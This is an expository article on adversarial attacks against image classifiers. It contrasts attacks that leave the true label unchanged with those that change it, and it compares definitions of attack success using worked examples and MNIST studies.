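# Consistent and inconsistent adversarial attacks: when a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged

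## What makes an attack consistent

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning classifier is a change to an input, usually a small one, intended to make the classifier err. The attack is *consistent* if the input's correct label stays the same and *inconsistent* if the correct label changes. A classifier that changes its output under a consistent attack has made a mistake, but one that does so under an inconsistent attack may be right. For example, if an image of a 3 is altered so that it looks like an 8, the classifier is right to output 8. The usual measure of robustness counts both changes in output as failures.

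A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. An image is a list of numbers, a few per pixel, so an input x is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The *ground truth* is the rule that generates the correct labels. It may assign each input a single label or, where the same input could reasonably carry different labels, a probability for each. Nobody can write this rule down for photographs, so we use human judgement instead. The *model* is the classifier under attack. It was trained on a finite set of examples, and nobody expects it to match the ground truth everywhere.

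The attacker adds a *perturbation* δ to the input x and feeds the model x + δ. A *budget* ε caps the size of δ, which depends on the choice of norm, so a budget means little unless the norm is stated. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest entry, ignoring sign. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ2 norm is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4, but the gap can be much larger in high dimensions. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a perturbation that shifts every pixel by 0.25 has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.25 and an ℓ2 norm of 7.

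*Robust error* puts these pieces together. Write y for the label of the original input and ŷ(x + δ) for the model's output on the altered one. Then

robust error = average over (x, y) of [ 1 if some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y, otherwise 0 ].

Robust error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget makes the model disagree with the original label. At ε = 0 no perturbation is possible, so robust error equals the *clean error*, the ordinary share of mistakes. In the formula, y is the label of x, and it stays fixed even if the right label for x + δ is different.

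### The panda

The best-known picture in the field shows why this seemed harmless. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a perturbation too faint to see, so a person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

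They built the perturbation with what they called the fast gradient sign method. It starts from the cost function J, the number that training tries to push down, which is high when the model does badly on x with label y. The gradient of J with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a nudge would raise the cost. The method moves each pixel by exactly ε in that direction:

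δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J).

For the panda, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small perturbation can be enough. The model multiplies each entry of the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, so a perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ, where w is the list of weights. If δ changes every entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the shift is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of entries. The shift therefore grows with n, while the ℓ∞ norm of δ stays at ε. With 100,000 entries, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score moves by 7, though no pixel changes by more than 0.007.

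"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that a classifier should give an image the same label before and after a perturbation too small for the image format to record. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to smaller differences. The paper limits this argument to "problems with well-separated classes", such as distinguishing pandas from gibbons.

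The same experiments then used perturbations far larger than rounding error. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε was 0.25, a quarter of the full range and more than a sensor would discard. A simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the attacked digits wrong, and a maxout network, a stronger model, got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. The justification for treating the labels as unchanged was that each MNIST pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. That is a fair argument for digits, but unlike the argument about precision, it depends on a human reader and a fact about this particular dataset, so someone has to make it again for each new dataset and perturbation budget.

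The assumption that the true class survives the perturbation underlies most practical work on robustness in computer vision, according to Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) in *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification*. Adversarial training, the standard defence, also relies on it. This method adds attacked inputs to the training data, and Goodfellow and colleagues compared it to having a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software package for running adversarial attacks, warns that a larger ε fools the model more often but makes the change easier for a human to detect. This advice does not address whether the change alters the true label, which is a separate question from whether a person notices it.

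Vilucchio and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the panda example. The altered picture still shows a panda, so the attack is consistent. If the perturbation had turned it into a picture of another animal, the attack would have been inconsistent. They regard vulnerability to consistent attacks as a genuine failure of the model, because the model does not capture something that stays constant and that people recognize easily.

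Evaluators can't tell from an attack's success rate alone whether a model needs repair, because that depends on whether the attacks are consistent. Suppose attacks succeed on 40% of inputs. If they are consistent, the model has a fault and it makes sense to repair it. If they change the true label, training the model to resist them would teach it to answer "panda" to a picture of a gibbon.

### Two lines in a plane

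The ground truth for photographs is inaccessible, so it helps to use an example where both the true label and the model are fully specified. Let the inputs be points (x1, x2) in a plane. The true label is the sign of x1, which is positive to the right of the vertical axis and negative to the left. The model predicts the sign of x1 + x2, so it uses the relevant coordinate but also an irrelevant one.

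The true label changes at the vertical axis, and the model's label changes at the diagonal x2 = −x1, which runs from upper left to lower right. These lines cross at the origin at 45 degrees and divide the plane into four wedges. The model agrees with the ground truth in the two 135-degree wedges and disagrees in the two 45-degree wedges. Just to the right of the lower half of the vertical axis, for instance, the true label is plus and the model outputs minus. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, a quarter of them lie in the 45-degree wedges, so the model's clean error, before any attack, is 25%.

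For example, the model correctly classifies the points (1, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.3). Both have the true label plus and a model score x1 + x2 of 0.5. The attacker has a budget of 0.6 in either norm. Because the model weights the two coordinates equally, the fast gradient sign method lowers both by the same amount, and lowering each by 0.3 is enough to change the prediction. The attacker could also leave x1 unchanged and lower x2 by 0.6.

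| Start | Perturbation | End | Model's label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | (−0.3, −0.3) | (0.7, −0.8) | minus | plus |
| (0.2, 0.3) | (−0.3, −0.3) | (−0.1, 0) | minus | minus |
| (1, −0.5) | (0, −0.6) | (1, −1.1) | minus | plus |
| (0.2, 0.3) | (0, −0.6) | (0.2, −0.3) | minus | plus |

Every attack in the table moves the model's score from 0.5 to −0.1 and flips its label, so the attacks can't be told apart from the model's outputs alone. But the diagonal push from (0.2, 0.3) moves the point across the vertical axis, where the correct label is minus, so the model's new label is correct. Robust error still counts this as a failure because the original label was plus. The fast gradient sign formula uses the model's gradient but not the ground truth, so whether it produces a consistent attack is a matter of chance.

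The vertical push, by contrast, leaves x1 unchanged and moves the point parallel to the true boundary, so it cannot change the true label, whatever the starting point or the size of the push. It fools the model only because the model wrongly uses x2. If the model predicted the sign of x1 alone, the push would not change its prediction.

Both perturbations work as attacks at the point (0.2, 0.3), so consistency is a property of a particular perturbation at a particular point, not of the point alone. An evaluator who has found only the diagonal attack there has not shown a flaw in the model, but has not ruled one out either.

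The table also includes a borderline case. When the diagonal push starts from (1, −0.5), the true label stays the same, but x1 drops from 1 to 0.7. The ground truth label is determined by x1, the *target score*. The attack therefore fails the stricter definition of consistency that Vilucchio and colleagues adopt, which requires the target score to stay unchanged.

Under the same budget, even a perfect model, one that predicts the sign of x1, can have a high robust error. Any point within 0.6 of the vertical axis can be moved across it. The model then correctly changes its label, but the change counts as a failure in robust error. If x1 follows a standard normal distribution, about 45% of inputs lie that close to the axis, so the model's robust error is about 45%. No consistent attack against it exists, because it is correct on every input, altered or not.

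The condition that classes be well separated fails here because inputs lie right up to the vertical axis on both sides. If the data left an empty strip wider than 0.6 on each side of the axis, no perturbation within the budget could change a true label. Every successful attack on a correctly classified point would then reveal a real mistake by the model, and robust error would count only real mistakes. The panda example seems to meet this condition, but whether a given dataset does is an empirical question.

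### Where the word comes from

A perturbation is consistent if the probability of each label given the input is the same at the altered input as at the original. The term comes from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), which studied why adversarial training tends to make models worse on ordinary inputs. Earlier explanations had supposed that no available classifier could do well on both ordinary and attacked inputs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues pointed out that researchers typically define adversarial perturbations as imperceptible to humans, so at least one classifier, the human, is both accurate and robust. They required perturbations to be consistent to rule out the older explanation, and looked for the cause of the trade-off in the limited amount of training data instead. Their examples go beyond faint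 noise to include small rotations, horizontal flips, changes of brightness, and, for text, replacing a word with a synonym. A forerunner, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), had already built the requirement into its examples as an "invariance property", which guarantees that the best predictor on ordinary inputs is also robust.

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) calls perturbations consistent if they do not change the ground-truth label. To ensure this for linear models, the paper allows only perturbations at right angles to the ground truth's weight vector, a restriction it credits to earlier work. In the plane above, that vector points along the x1 axis, so the vertical pushes are allowed and the diagonal ones are not. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for keeping the label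 unchanged, as the borderline case shows.

In a 2025 paper revised for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Vilucchio and colleagues adopt the right-angle condition and focus on the distinction between consistent and inconsistent attacks. They study when consistent attacks exist and how much damage those attacks do. They also call consistent attacks "proper" and inconsistent ones "improper".

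"Inconsistent" is more ambiguous than "consistent". Donhauser and colleagues describe ordinary adversarial training as training "with inconsistent perturbations", by which they mean any perturbation within the budget, whether or not it changes the true label. All four attacks in the table, including the vertical pushes, would be inconsistent in this sense. Vilucchio and colleagues use the word both ways. In their introduction, an inconsistent example is one whose true class has changed, but when they compare consistent with inconsistent errors, they obtain the inconsistent version by dropping the condition on the ground truth. It is clearer to call an attack *unrestricted* when only the budget limits it, and *label-changing* when it moves the input to a point with a different true label.

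The same literature also uses "consistent" in other senses. Goodfellow and colleagues begin by saying that models "consistently misclassify" adversarial examples, meaning reliably. In the paper that defines consistent perturbations, Raghunathan and colleagues also call a classifier consistent with the perturbed data when it fits that data.

The statistical sense of "consistent" is the one most likely to mislead. Statisticians call an estimator, a procedure for learning from data, consistent if its results converge to the best possible ones as the data grow. *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) uses the word this way, for a training procedure whose adversarial risk approaches the lowest achievable value. For linear classifiers, the paper shows that the gap to that value shrinks roughly like √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of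 examples, so four times the data about halves the bound on the gap. Its title resembles that of the paper by Vilucchio and colleagues, which also studies linear classifiers and also appeared at ICML. But Dohmatob's consistency describes how a training procedure behaves as n grows, whereas the consistency of an attack concerns one altered input and the rule that labels it.

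## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An attacker turns an input x into a nearby input x′ = x + δ, and the model gives it the label h(x′). Whether the attack succeeded depends on what the evaluator compares that label with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers had been making three different comparisons. An attack can count as successful if h(x′) differs from the model's original label h(x), from the original input's true label c(x), or from the altered input's true label c(x′). Other researchers also require that the true label stay the same, so that c(x′) = c(x).

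| Definition | The attack succeeds if | The evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the model |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the model and the true label of x |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the model and the true label of x′ |
| Label-preserving | h(x) = c(x) = c(x′), but h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the model and the true labels of x and x′ |

### What speaks for each comparison

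Prediction change is the easiest criterion to measure because it needs no true labels. An evaluator compares the model's outputs on x and x′. For a model that is usually right, this gives a reasonable indication of how easily someone can change its output. But the change may correct an error. Suppose the true label of a point in the plane is the sign of x1, and the model outputs the sign of x1 + x2. At (0.3, −0.5) the model wrongly outputs minus. Raising x2 by 0.3 gives (0.3, −0.2), where the model correctly outputs plus, and this correction counts as a successful attack under prediction change.

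Ordinary robust error uses the corrupted-instance definition, which treats x′ as a damaged copy of x, so the classifier must recover the label of x. Sometimes this is the right aim. If rain smudges a 3 in a postcode so that anyone would read it as an 8, the post office still wants the digit the sender wrote. The definition is also practical, since a labelled test set supplies c(x). It is unsuitable when the goal is to classify x′ itself, because if the perturbation changes the true label, a classifier that gives the correct new label is counted as wrong.

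The *error region* is the set of inputs on which the model and the ground truth disagree. Under the error-region definition, an attack succeeds if x′ lies in that set, so every success is a mistake by the model. Diochnos and colleagues recommend this definition as the default for that reason. The perfect model in the plane has an empty error region, so no attack on it can succeed, despite its high robust error. The drawback is that checking whether an attack succeeded requires the true label of x′, which no test set contains because the attacker has just created x′.

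All three definitions agree under two assumptions. The first, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity", is that c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ within the budget. This makes the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions equivalent. The second is that the model is right at x, so h(x) = c(x). When both hold, prediction change is equivalent to the other two conditions. Diochnos and colleagues accept both assumptions for photographs that look unchanged to people and that the model classified correctly before the attack. They also separate the definition of a successful attack from the method of estimating how many exist. An evaluator who can't obtain c(x′) may use one of the other comparisons as an approximation, as long as truth proximity is plausible for the data and the budget.

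The definitions require only that a suitable x′ exists, not that anyone can find it. The model may therefore be vulnerable at x even if an attack algorithm fails there.

### A case where the definitions disagree

Diochnos and colleagues measured how much the choice matters on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a string of n bits, and all strings are equally likely. The attacker flips bits, and the size of the attack is the number of flips (the Hamming distance). The ground truth is a *monotone conjunction*, which outputs "yes" if every bit at a fixed list of positions is 1. The model is another conjunction with its own list. Robustness here means the average number of bits an attacker must flip to succeed.

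Suppose n = 100 and the true list has 20 positions. The true label of a random string is then "yes" with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts with a list of all 100 positions and removes any position that holds a 0 in a training example labelled "yes". Diochnos and colleagues gave it 7,232 examples. Those examples are so unlikely to include a "yes" that FIND-S almost always returns the full list. The resulting model outputs "no" for every string except the one with all ones. It is wrong on only about one string in a million, even though it doesn't identify which positions matter.

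An attacker must turn every 0 into a 1 to change this model's output from "no" to "yes". A random string has about 50 zeros, so robustness under prediction change is about 50. For a model with k positions on its list, the exact value is k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. Corrupted-instance robustness is nearly the same, because the model was almost always right before the attack.

The error region is much closer. About 10 of the 20 relevant positions hold a 0, and setting those to 1 makes the true label "yes" while the model still outputs "no". Error-region robustness is therefore about 10. Experiments with 500 runs per target size showed the same pattern. For true lists of 20 to 99 positions, prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness stayed near half the length of the model's list, while error-region robustness stayed near half the length of the true list.

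Diochnos and colleagues treat this gap as a reason to prefer the error region, since the other comparisons make the model look about five times as hard to fool. But the ten-bit attack works by changing the true label. If the attacker has to keep the true label at "no", no attack exists, because the model outputs "yes" only for the all-ones string, whose true label is also "yes". So for practically every input, an attacker needs 50 flips, needs 10, or cannot succeed, depending on the definition. The model's output stays the same when the true label changes, and a search limited to label-preserving perturbations will not find that fault.

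The size of the gap depends on what kind of error the model makes. Diochnos and colleagues also tested a swapping algorithm from Leslie Valiant's work on evolvability, which here searches among lists of at most eight positions. When the true list had 20 positions or more, all three measures were almost equal. This is because the model's list is so short that an attacker can turn its output to "yes" in about four flips, long before the true label changes.

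### A limit for every imperfect classifier

Diochnos and colleagues also used the error-region definition to prove a limit on the robustness of any classifier on uniformly distributed n-bit strings, whatever the ground truth. If the model errs on 1% of strings and n is large, an attacker can raise the error rate to 50% by flipping up to 1.17√n bits per string, and to 99% by flipping up to 2.34√n. At n = 10,000 these are 117 and 234 bits, or about 1.2% and 2.3% of the string. The bounds that hold for every n are weaker, at 1.52√n and 3.04√n.

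The proof starts with the error region, which holds 1% of all strings, and adds every string within r flips of it. The enlarged set contains exactly the strings from which an attacker with r flips can reach an error. An isoperimetric inequality, related to the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary for its area, shows that the set that grows most slowly is a Hamming ball, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones. The number of ones in a random string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, so a ball that holds 1% of strings ends 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. It has to grow by 2.33 × √n/2, or about 1.17√n, to reach the mean and contain half of all strings. Any other error region of the same size grows at least as fast.

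*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to any concentrated space, meaning one where most points lie close to any set that holds at least half the probability. Examples include strings with independent entries, whether or not the entries are uniform, and points on a high-dimensional sphere. Changes of order √n again suffice in these spaces. Neither paper establishes the result for photographs.

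These theorems guarantee that the model misclassifies x′, but not that x′ has the same true label as x, so they don't show that consistent attacks exist. The attacker may reach the error region by changing the true label while the model's prediction stays the same, as in the ten-bit attack.

### Requiring the true label to stay the same

A definition that covers only consistent attacks has to compare the ground truth at x and x′. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) proposes one that requires h(x′) ≠ h(x) and c(x′) = c(x). The paper calls the ground truth an *oracle*, a noise-free process that generates the correct labels, such as a group of human annotators.

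Wang and colleagues also measure the size of a perturbation differently. They split the oracle into a step that extracts features from the input and a step that chooses a label from those features, and they require x and x′ to be close in the extracted features. Someone reading a handwritten 0 ignores the background, so even a large change to background pixels counts as small. In the plane, the oracle's only feature is x1, so a vertical perturbation of any length has size zero. The model also uses x2, and Wang and colleagues prove that a single unnecessary feature can make a classifier vulnerable.

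According to Wang and colleagues, the condition on the label is redundant if the oracle is continuous almost everywhere, and most earlier work had implicitly assumed this. But continuity in the ordinary mathematical sense isn't enough when the allowed distance is fixed. For example, if the true label is the sign of x1, it is continuous everywhere except on the vertical axis, but a shift of 0.1 can still change the label of a point with x1 = 0.05. An evaluator can drop the condition only if the inputs lie farther from the true boundary than the allowed distance.

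The oracle can be an automated check instead of a person. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker alters a malicious PDF file until a learned detector classifies it as benign. Opening the file in a virtual machine then shows whether it is still malicious. An evaluator can obtain c(x′) by running this check on every altered file. Such oracles exist for many security tasks, where the learned classifier is used because it is faster or needs fewer resources.

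Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, also require the model to be right at x. They treat a mistake at x as an ordinary classification error, whatever happens at x′. This matters because, if there are two classes and the model's output changes while the true label does not, the model is wrong at exactly one of the two points, and that point could be x. Wang and colleagues' definition counts the correction from (0.3, −0.5) to (0.3, −0.2) as an adversarial example if x2 may move that far. Vilucchio and colleagues' definition of a consistent attack does too, because it also requires only that the model's output change. Their error measures avoid the problem by comparing the output with the true label.

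According to Diochnos and colleagues, the definition used by Suggala and colleagues requires the model's output h(x′) to differ from both true labels, c(x) and c(x′). With two classes, this forces the true label to stay the same, because c(x) and c(x′) must both be the one label the model didn't output. With more classes, the true label can change. If an attacker changed an image of a panda into one of a gibbon and the model output "bus", the output would still differ from both true labels.

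### Four perturbations of one point

The point (0.2, 0.5) shows how the definitions differ. Its true label is plus, and the model's score x1 + x2 is 0.7, so the model classifies it correctly. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions therefore always agree here and share a column. The last column adds the requirement of Vilucchio and colleagues that the target score x1 stay exactly the same. All four perturbations fit a budget of 0.8 in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

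| Perturbation | End | True label | Model's label | Prediction change, corrupted instance | Error region | Label-preserving | Score-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.8) | (0.2, −0.3) | plus | minus | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (−0.1, −0.7) | (0.1, −0.2) | plus | minus | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (−0.5, −0.3) | (−0.3, 0.2) | minus | minus | yes | no | no | no |
| (−0.4, 0) | (−0.2, 0.5) | minus | plus | no | yes | no | no |

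The first three perturbations are of kinds we have already seen. One leaves x1 unchanged, one is a borderline case, and one changes the true label to a new one that the model correctly predicts.

With (−0.4, 0), the true label changes but the model's output doesn't. Only the error-region definition counts this as a success. The model's mistake can be the one that matters, for instance if an attacker wants to change what an input is without changing the classifier's output. But it is not a consistent attack, and the usual remedy, training the model to output plus everywhere within 0.4 of (0.2, 0.5), would teach it the wrong label at (−0.2, 0.5).

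### Accuracy against robustness

Whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the definition of a successful attack. Earlier theoretical work suggested that a highly accurate classifier must be easy to attack. Suggala and colleagues attribute this conclusion to the lack of a requirement that the true label stay the same. Like the perfect model in the plane, a classifier that correctly labels two nearby inputs from different classes must change its output between them, which is a vulnerability under the prediction-change definition.

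Suggala and colleagues judge a classifier by the sum

clean error + λ × adversarial risk,

where adversarial risk is the share of inputs that allow an attack under their label-preserving definition, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight on robustness. A *Bayes-optimal* classifier outputs the likelier label at every input, so no classifier has a lower clean error. Suppose the ground truth used to judge attacks is itself Bayes optimal. Then every classifier that minimizes the sum is Bayes optimal, whatever the value of λ. The ground truth achieves the lowest possible clean error, and its adversarial risk is zero because it can't disagree with itself. It therefore minimizes both terms at once, and there is nothing to trade off. If the reference is not Bayes optimal, for example because the human annotators make systematic mistakes, the two terms favour different classifiers and the trade-off returns.

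Under the older definitions, the same conclusion requires the *margin condition* that the probability of drawing an input within ε of a differently labelled point is zero. If no Bayes-optimal rule satisfies this condition, then for large enough λ the classifiers that minimize the sum are not Bayes optimal, so increasing robustness reduces accuracy.

Suggala and colleagues tested this on points spread evenly over two squares of side 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Within each square, 70% of points had the majority label, which was minus on the left and plus on the right. The squares leave an empty strip from x1 = −1 to x1 = 1, so the margin condition holds for ε up to 1 under the ℓ∞ norm. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points under the older definition kept a clean error of 0.3, the lowest possible, for every ε up to 1. For ε above 1, the clean error could exceed 0.3 when λ was large.

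Accurate classifiers can still lack robustness in practice, even though accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle. In another construction by Suggala and colleagues, only k of the input's d coordinates carry information about the class. A linear classifier has the right weights on those k coordinates and small weights, of size 1/√(d − k), on all the others. If the classes are far enough apart, its clean error is within 0.02 of the best possible. But small pushes on all the irrelevant coordinates add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. They act like the vertical push in the plane example, spread over many dimensions. The push needed per coordinate shrinks like 1/√(d − k), and it fools the classifier on at least 95% of inputs without changing any true labels. The label-preserving definition therefore removes the apparent trade-off but still counts these pushes as successful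 attacks.

The case is harder when the irrelevant coordinates are always zero in the data. Any weights on them then give the same clean error, and gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves those weights at their random starting values. Suggala and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier is optimal on the data but, with high probability, has an adversarial risk of at least 95%. Inputs like the attacked ones never occur in the data, so the data can't determine their true labels. The result therefore depends on assuming that the true labelling rule ignores those coordinates. For photographs, human judgement has to determine the true labels of such inputs.

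### Label, label distribution or score

The definitions so far give each input a single true label. If the same input can carry different labels, an evaluator has to decide what must stay unchanged. Vilucchio and colleagues describe how these labels arise in two steps. A target score g(x) reduces the input to one number, and a *link function* φ turns that number into the probability of the plus label, so that P(y = plus | x) = φ(g(x)). In the plane, g(x) = x1 and φ jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, but the logistic link, φ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), rises smoothly.

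An attack can leave the true label unchanged in three senses. It can preserve the more likely label, the label distribution P(y | x) (as Raghunathan and colleagues require), or the target score (as Vilucchio and colleagues require). Suppose the link is logistic and an attack lowers the score from 2 to 0.5. The plus label remains more likely, but its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.62. The attack preserves the label in the first sense, which is the weakest, but changes both the distribution and the score.

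If the score is unchanged, so is the distribution, and if the distribution is unchanged, so is the more likely label. Under the logistic link, different scores always give different probabilities, so the score and distribution conditions are equivalent. Under the step link in the plane, every probability is 0 or 1, so the distribution stays the same whenever the label does, and the score condition is stricter than the other two.

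Even under the strict condition, an annotator may record different labels for x and x′. If the label plus has probability 0.88 at both points, two independently drawn labels will differ about 21% of the time. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat an unchanged label distribution as the natural statistical counterpart of an unchanged label.

Requiring only that the likelier label stay the same tests whether the model's new output is wrong, which is what most evaluators want to know. But this condition treats very different mistakes alike. Suppose the model switches to minus after the attack. Minus would be correct 12% of the time at a score of 2, 38% of the time at 0.5, and almost half the time just above zero. An attack that lowers the score toward zero succeeds partly by weakening the real evidence for plus. The score condition excludes such attacks, so any that remain must exploit something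 in the model that has no bearing on the truth. The score condition is also easier to handle mathematically. For a linear score, it allows the same directions for every input, whereas the attacks that preserve the likelier label depend on how far the input lies from the true boundary.

The strict condition misses some real faults. For example, at the point (1, −0.2) in the plane, the model's score is 0.8. An attacker who must keep x1 fixed would have to lower x2 by more than 0.8, which exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.6, so no consistent attack exists at this point under the score condition. But the perturbation (−0.41, −0.41) has length 0.58 and leads to (0.59, −0.61), where the true label is still plus and the model outputs minus.

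Because of the strict condition, any attack that changes the target score is inconsistent under the formal definition by Vilucchio and colleagues. Both (−0.1, −0.7) and (−0.5, −0.3) in the table are inconsistent in this sense, but only (−0.5, −0.3) changes the true label. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the model was right to change its output just because an attack is inconsistent.

Every score-preserving perturbation also preserves the label, but some label-preserving perturbations change the score. The share of inputs open to score-preserving attacks is therefore at most the share open to label-preserving attacks, and Vilucchio and colleagues present their measures as conservative lower bounds. A high value is strong evidence of a fault, but a model with a value of zero may still be vulnerable to label-preserving attacks that change the score. Ordinary robust error can only overstate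 the share of inputs open to label-preserving attacks, because it allows every perturbation within the budget.

They suggest a possible extension that tolerates small changes in the score, so that an attack would qualify if |g(x + δ) − g(x)| < η for some chosen η. With η = 0.15, the perturbation (−0.1, −0.7) would count as consistent. For the plane, this condition is the same as the closeness in the oracle's features that Wang and colleagues require. Under a logistic link, whose slope is at most 1/4, a score change smaller than η changes the label probability by less than η/4. But the true label can still change within the tolerance, since η = 0.15 would allow a point's score to move from 0.05 to −0.05. Near the true boundary, an evaluator would still have to check that c(x′) = c(x).

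## Why a small or invisible change can still change the label

An evaluator rarely has the true label of an altered input, so most tests restrict the perturbation and assume that the label stays the same. Some tests limit the perturbation's size, as measured by a norm, and others require that people not notice it. Neither restriction guarantees that the true label is unchanged, and a perturbation can violate both without changing the label.

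In the plane, even a tiny step changes the true label if it crosses the vertical axis. A large change can also leave the label the same. Rotating a handwritten 3 by 20 degrees turns some pixels from blank to full ink, so the ℓ∞ norm of the change is close to 1, the largest possible, but the digit is still a 3. Size also doesn't reliably predict what people notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a photograph by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but, for most images, a large one in any of the usual norms.

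A visible change can leave the true label unchanged. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested people on images from an attack that can succeed by altering only 2% of the pixels, near the border and away from the main object. The attack can make a network classify a daisy as a jaguar, although the daisy looks the same as before.

An invisible change can alter the label when the label doesn't depend on what people perceive. If the task is to say whether the average brightness of an image is above one half, adding 1/255 to every pixel of an image that averages 0.499 changes the right answer, and no one would see it. Even when people do set the labels, invisible steps can add up to a visible change. Suppose someone fades a 3 into an 8 in a thousand steps, each too small to see. Most people call the first image a 3 and the last one an 8, so at some step the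 majority answer has to change. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated images on the class boundaries of neural networks and found that people took longer to respond to the ones they disagreed about.

People can also notice some of the small perturbations that researchers' usual budgets allow. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked people to spot perturbed images at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones with some regularity. A budget of 8/255 is standard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

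### Digits that change class within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for small perturbations that change the true label but not the model's output. They call the results *invariance-based* adversarial examples, because the model's output stays the same when it should change. They call the more familiar kind, where the model's output changes, *sensitivity-based*. In the plane, moving (0.2, 0.5) to (−0.2, 0.5) is an invariance-based attack. The definition needs a limit on the size of the perturbation, since otherwise an attacker could replace an 8 with any 3 that the model already mistakes for an 8.

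The experiments used MNIST, the only dataset on which anyone had trained models with strong robustness to norm-bounded attacks. To alter a test digit, the program first collects training images with a different label. It then rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shears them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%, all of which should leave their labels unchanged. Finally, it picks the transformed image closest to the test digit as a target.

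Under an ℓ∞ budget, the program moves every pixel of the test digit toward the target by at most ε. It picks target classes that make the result convincing, so a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4. The ℓ0 version, which counts how many pixels change, finds the pixels where the digit and target differ by more than half the range and groups them into clusters. It tries every subset of clusters because often only one matters, as in one example where a single cluster separates an 8 from a 3. A generative model then scores the candidates by how much they look like a digit of the new class. This halves the number of changed pixels on average.

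The program doesn't use the classifier under attack, so the same images can be used to test many models. Tramèr and colleagues generated 100 altered digits for each attack, and one of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that kept the changes within the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. People labelled the unaltered digits reliably, with everyone agreeing on 98 of the 100 and over 90% agreeing on the other two.

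The first two columns of numbers below show how often the alterations succeeded. The last three show how often each model gave the new label on images where people's most common answer had changed.

| Budget | New label, automated | New label, by hand | Undefended model agrees | Model trained at ℓ∞ 0.3 agrees | Binary-ABS agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | not reported | 80% | 56% | 47% |
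| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Successful ℓ0 attacks changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. All the models classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly, but the two defended ones did worse than the undefended one on every kind of altered digit. Binary-ABS, a defence that kept 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks at ε = 0.4, matched the new label people gave the altered digits only 8% of the time. Some of these percentages are based on few images, since only about twenty automatically altered digits changed label at ε = 0.3, but the pattern is the same in all three rows.

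### What a certificate guarantees

The clearest case is a model with *certified* robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change its output. Tramèr and colleagues tested a 2019 model whose certificate covers 87% of MNIST test digits at ε = 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, much as the certificate would suggest. But it matched people's labels on only 63% of those digits, and on only 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand.

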